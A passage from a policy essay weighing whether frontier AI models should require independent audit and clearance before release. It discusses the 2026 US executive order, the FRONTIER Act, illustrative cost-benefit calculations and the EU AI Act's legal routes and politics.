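President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". Public release may come later still, since these partners get early access.

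An earlier draft reportedly included a 90-day voluntary review. The White House withdrew it after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, urged the president to reconsider, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The 12-week audit planned for Tarn 2 would have fitted into 90 days, but 30 days would be too short even for its five-week capability tests.

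The order does not require a model to reach any particular result. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model could complete the process without any assessment related to biological weapons. Before the signing, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that companies should not help design their own review.

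Voluntary testing still has advantages. It can start within months, and intelligence agencies know things about attackers that no private auditor does. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order's commitment to testing before release and wants the National Security Agency to lead the testing.

But the US government blocked Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that same month even though it had no clearance law. A company might well prefer a published standard and a deadline to a sudden block after its customers have come to depend on the model.

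### Compulsory audits under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out its three levels of duties. All developers of such models must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they deploy it.

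Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The developer chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result.

The strictest level applies to companies with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. They must hire a licensed verifier, who judges whether their safeguards are good enough and reports at least every six months. This is much more demanding than the Illinois audit, which checks compliance with a framework that the company wrote. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is flawed because a very useful model could pass despite a very high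 risk, and optimistic forecasts of its benefits would make passing easier.

None of these checks delays a release. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. Violating a suspension order costs up to $10 million a day, while other breaches of the audit and reporting duties cost up to $1 million. For a company that earns €7.1 million a day from its model, as in the earlier example, only the higher penalty would make ignoring the order unprofitable.

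The bill would also take effect slowly. If Congress had passed it on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due 180 days later, on 28 August. Even if the government licensed a suitable verifier that same day, the largest companies would have until August 2028 to hire one.

In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This support is little evidence that OpenAI would agree to wait for clearance, since the bill would let it keep releasing models while the auditors worked.

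The bill has not reached a vote. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But on 19 November Trahan outlined a different version, under which federal officials could order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, had called in July for powers to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

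The new version would also preserve state laws stricter than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

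The American proposal closest to requiring clearance is Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline of a National AI Charter Act, under which high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release. It also includes federal charters that companies would have to renew every ten years, so it would regulate far more than a model's launch.

### The case for waiting

Supporters of audits usually begin with the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how self-checking has worked in other industries. Hatheway points out that drug companies must run clinical trials under rules set by a public authority. Anthropic may have acted responsibly when it held back its Mythos model over cybersecurity risks, but Hatheway objects to a system in which safety depends on who happens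 to run the company.

This is a strong argument for independent audits, but a weaker one for making release wait. Under the FRONTIER Act, someone other than the developer would also check the developer's work, but later. The case for requiring clearance first depends mostly on what could happen before that later check.

Some harm is permanent. If attackers use a model to start an epidemic, switching off the model will not end the epidemic. Fines come too late to protect the victims, and they deter less than they seem to. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million under the AI Act. If its model contributed to a disaster costing €1 trillion, the fine would be 0.06% of the damage, and the company could not pay the rest even if a court ordered it to.

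Faster powers would help with lesser dangers. Interim measures and daily penalties could stop a harmful service within days, so not every flaw justifies waiting. A rough calculation shows which do. Suppose the 14-week wait for audit and decision costs a large company €700 million in profit and its customers just as much. As in the earlier example, 5% of models have a serious flaw and the audit catches 80% of those. If a flawed model causes a disaster with probability q, at a cost of €1 trillion, waiting is worthwhile when:

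0.05 × 0.8 × q × €1 trillion > €1.4 billion

q > 3.5%

Now suppose a short screen first shows that 80 of every 100 models have no dangerous abilities. The other 20 include all five flawed ones, so 25% of the models that have to wait are flawed:

0.25 × 0.8 × q × €1 trillion > €1.4 billion

q > 0.7%

These figures are invented and leave out the losses from wrongly refusing sound models, but they show why a screen makes waiting much easier to justify and why hosted models differ from models with published weights. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, an audit that runs alongside sales will find most flaws by week 14, so q covers only those 14 weeks. If the company publishes the weights, q covers all the years in which somebody might use a copy.

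Tarn should therefore have to wait for clearance before it publishes the weights of Tarn 2. If the screen finds dangerous abilities or cannot rule them out, Tarn should also have to wait before releasing the model in any other form. If the screen rules them out, Tarn could open the chat app at once while any remaining checks continue.

### Delay and the position of small companies

Trump dropped the May draft of the executive order over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). That draft was voluntary too, so a compulsory wait would presumably have worried the president more. CCIA, a technology trade group, warns against rules that are "overly restrictive" and not calibrated to risk. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal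 government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. That estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions and covers only state laws, so it doesn't measure what clearance would cost.

Delaying release can also reduce safety. A model that finds security holes helps the people who repair them, and they must work with weaker tools until it is released.

The best reply is that much of the work can happen during training, and that defenders can get limited access early. This shortens the wait but does not remove it. Major models come out roughly every 110 days. With a wait of fourteen weeks (98 days), a company that releases at that pace would have a finished model waiting for clearance almost all the time. Americans would use models that Europeans could not yet buy, and some European customers would reach them through foreign servers, without any of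 the protections.

Large companies can bear such a wait more easily. If Tarn pays €400,000 a week in salaries and has no other product to sell, 14 weeks cost it €5.6 million:

14 × €400,000 = €5.6 million

Its reduced audit fee of €40,000 hardly matters beside that, so charging fees by turnover is a poor answer to this objection. A guaranteed decision date and an early pilot with paying customers would help more, but a company with one model will still suffer more than Google.

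Large developers may tolerate rules that hurt their smaller competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, and the journalist Rebecca Kern expects similar federal rules to meet less industry resistance as a result. But these laws mostly exempt small companies or give them lighter duties, which weakens the case for this idea.

Exempting Tarn from clearance would solve its problem but create a worse one, because a developer's size is close to irrelevant to the risk that its model helps someone make biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires no audit of a company that spends less than $1 billion on AI over three years, however dangerous its model is.

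### Immature tests and too few auditors

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, acknowledges that advanced models are becoming harder to assess, and that assessing them well takes great expertise and enough time (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that lawmakers cannot write perfect rules and then leave them unchanged. Fathom prefers competing verifiers who keep improving their methods and can lose their licences if their work proves unsound.

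Supporters of clearance can answer that the law need not fix the tests permanently, since the Commission could revise the criteria every year. They can also argue that weak tests are a problem when companies judge their own models, because if nobody can tell whether Tarn 2 is dangerous, Tarn's own opinion that it is safe deserves little weight.

That reply works for audits in general, but less well for a ban on release. A poor test misleads some readers when it appears in a published report, but when it decides clearance it can keep a sound product off the market or give a dangerous one official approval. In the earlier example, where five models in 100 were flawed, about 70% of audit failures were wrong before the second review.

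The main disagreement is about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty about a model's safety. A clearance law makes Tarn wait until the evidence is good enough, while a disclosure law lets Tarn release the model and leaves the public with the risk. Someone who thinks most models are harmless will prefer disclosure, and someone who thinks a single mistake could kill thousands will prefer clearance, even if they agree completely about the quality of the tests.

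The shortage of auditors makes the choice harder. Brundage and colleagues want the number of audit providers to grow quickly without a loss of quality, which is difficult. The usual reply is to start with a few companies and fund training through the levy. But if demand still exceeds supply, requiring clearance will limit how many models can be released each year, and the Office will be under pressure to approve weak auditors.

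The FRONTIER Act deals with a shortage of auditors by starting the verifier duty only after the government has licensed an organisation that can do the work. The EU could do the same, but if no auditor is ready by a fixed date, the AI Office should carry out the most urgent audits itself. Otherwise a lasting shortage would postpone the audit requirement indefinitely.

### False reassurance

Brundage and colleagues support audits but warn that they could become a "checkbox exercise". The best defence is to publish each clearance with its limits and have it expire after a major update to the model.

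Customers may still read only the word "cleared". In the example with five flawed models in 100, the audit reduces the share of flawed models on the market from 5% to about 1.2%. Suppose customers then drop their own checks, so that each remaining flaw does five times as much damage:

1.2% × 5 = 6%

The public would be slightly worse off than with no audit. This is an extreme case, since a hospital will not stop testing its software just because a regulator has looked at the underlying model. But some companies will stop, and publishing the limits cannot help people who never read them. The law should at least state that clearance is no defence in a lawsuit over harm, so that providers and their customers keep a reason to be careful.

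### Models that companies never release

Stricter release rules give companies more reason to keep a strong model in-house. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never deploys it externally. Ziosi and colleagues expect California to need new measures if AI fully automates AI research.

Supporters of clearance can reply that the law should also require a check before major internal use. That might work for Tarn, but the EU has little power over what American developers do at home, so the requirement would fail for most of the strongest models.

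The American FRONTIER Act cannot block or delay an ordinary release, but it could prevent some accidents that an EU clearance decision would come too late to stop. Its verifiers must examine internal use of models, and its emergency orders can restrict that use. Trahan's revised version would add audits of how AI systems help to build new models.

### Legal routes in the EU

The EU has four ways to demand more outside scrutiny, but only an amendment could make every provider wait for clearance.

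| Route | Who decides | What it could impose | What it could not impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter Code of Practice | The drafters, the Commission and the companies that choose to sign | An outside audit before release, for signatories | A duty on companies that refuse to sign |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Detailed methods for tests and audits | A duty to use the standard |
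| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | New thresholds, benchmarks and documentation | A new duty to be audited or cleared |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and the member states, on a proposal from the Commission | Audits, clearance and penalties | A disproportionate ban |

A stricter Code would be the quickest option. It could commit signatories to holding a model back until an independent auditor has given an opinion, and it could drop the exemption for companies that cannot find an evaluator. The Commission could then ask companies outside the Code how they reach the same level of safety without an audit. But the AI Office would still have no power to refuse a model, because a voluntary code cannot give a public authority powers that the law does not. Some companies might also leave the Code if it became too strict. Meta's refusal to sign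 shows that a large provider can manage without it.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, a benefit the Code does not offer. The standard could also specify how many specialists should attack a filter, for how long and with what access, which would make later audits much easier to compare. However, providers could still choose another adequate method, and standards take years to write. Late standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

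The Commission can use delegated acts to amend or supplement certain details of a law. Under Article 51, it can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks, which would determine how many models an audit duty covered if one existed. Under Article 53, it can update the list of technical documents that providers must keep. It could perhaps require them to record which outsiders tested a model, what access they had and what they found. That would be a modest improvement and would need no new law. But the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the member states, and a ban on releasing a product without approval is surely an essential element.

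An amendment would add the clearance duty to Article 55 and extend Article 93 so that the Commission could enforce the duty directly. The AI Act entered into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. The July 2026 amendments took about eight months, but they mostly postponed and simplified duties, which is easier than creating one. If the Commission proposed clearance early in 2027, companies would probably not have to comply before 2028, and the duty could easily start as late as 2030.

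### Proportionality

Under the EU treaties, a law may not go further than its aim requires. The Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to conduct a business, and any limit on that freedom must be proportionate. Courts ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work equally well, and whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit.

A provider that challenged the clearance requirement could argue that milder options, namely audits after release, daily penalties and emergency suspensions, protect the public just as well. This argument might succeed for a hosted model without dangerous abilities, but it is much weaker for a model whose weights are published or one that could seriously help someone make biological weapons.

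Scientific uncertainty alone would not invalidate the law. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists disagreed about the danger to people. The court also held that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough to justify such a measure. Lawmakers should therefore collect evidence of what models can do, such as the cyber tests and the break-ins of 2026, and explain why they consider each group of models dangerous enough to require clearance before release.

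EU judges usually give lawmakers wide discretion in complex technical matters. The EU already requires approval for medicines, and Article 75(1e) is a smaller precedent within the AI Act. A clearance requirement would be easier to defend in court if it set short deadlines, required reasons for every refusal, allowed appeals and exempted models that pass the screen. A rule that made every model above 10²⁵ operations wait, however harmless, would be the hardest to defend.

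### The politics of 2026

Virkkunen said on 9 October that Europe's existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her view matters because an amendment normally has to start with a Commission proposal.

In the same month, Virkkunen warned that fierce competition might lead companies to release insufficiently tested products, TVN24 reports. She also clarified that about ten companies received the safety questions in the August requests and about 20 received the copyright questions. The Commission sent the companies guidance on how external evaluations should work.

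These positions are compatible if the Commission believes that questions, guidance and the threat of fines will make companies test properly. They are harder to reconcile if a company ignores the guidance, because it can still release its model first and argue later. Virkkunen is right that the Commission can investigate rogue agents under current law, but that does not give it the power to check a model before people use it.

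Civil-society groups have mostly asked the Commission to use its existing powers. In a letter before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners urged Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to use them "with confidence and resolve". Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks just because there had been no visible warning. That six-month period ends in early February 2027, and by early December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic.

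In June, Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to approve the amendments that delayed the high-risk rules. Co-rapporteur Arba Kokalari called this "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", The Brussels Times reported. The same package extended some exemptions for small companies to slightly larger ones, which suggests that many members would want similar relief from an audit law.

In November, Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution on AI in EU institutions and democracy. The resolution called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and for an "observatory" to help Parliament's committees judge the effects of AI laws. The Brussels Times doesn't mention any demand in the resolution that models be approved before release, but a majority that wants such an international agreement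 might still be open to requiring approval.

American pressure makes any new duty politically riskier for the EU. After the Commission announced its €890 million fine against Google, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. A clearance law would also apply to Tarn, but most of the models it delayed would probably be American, and Trump has refused to create such a requirement at home.

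Commissioner Virkkunen expects the difference between EU and US rules to shrink. At a summit in September, Virkkunen argued that the United States is reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws, while the US government took the opposite view (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). If Congress made audits compulsory, American companies would already have much of the evidence that the AI Office would ask for, and the dispute would mainly be about the extra weeks of waiting for clearance.
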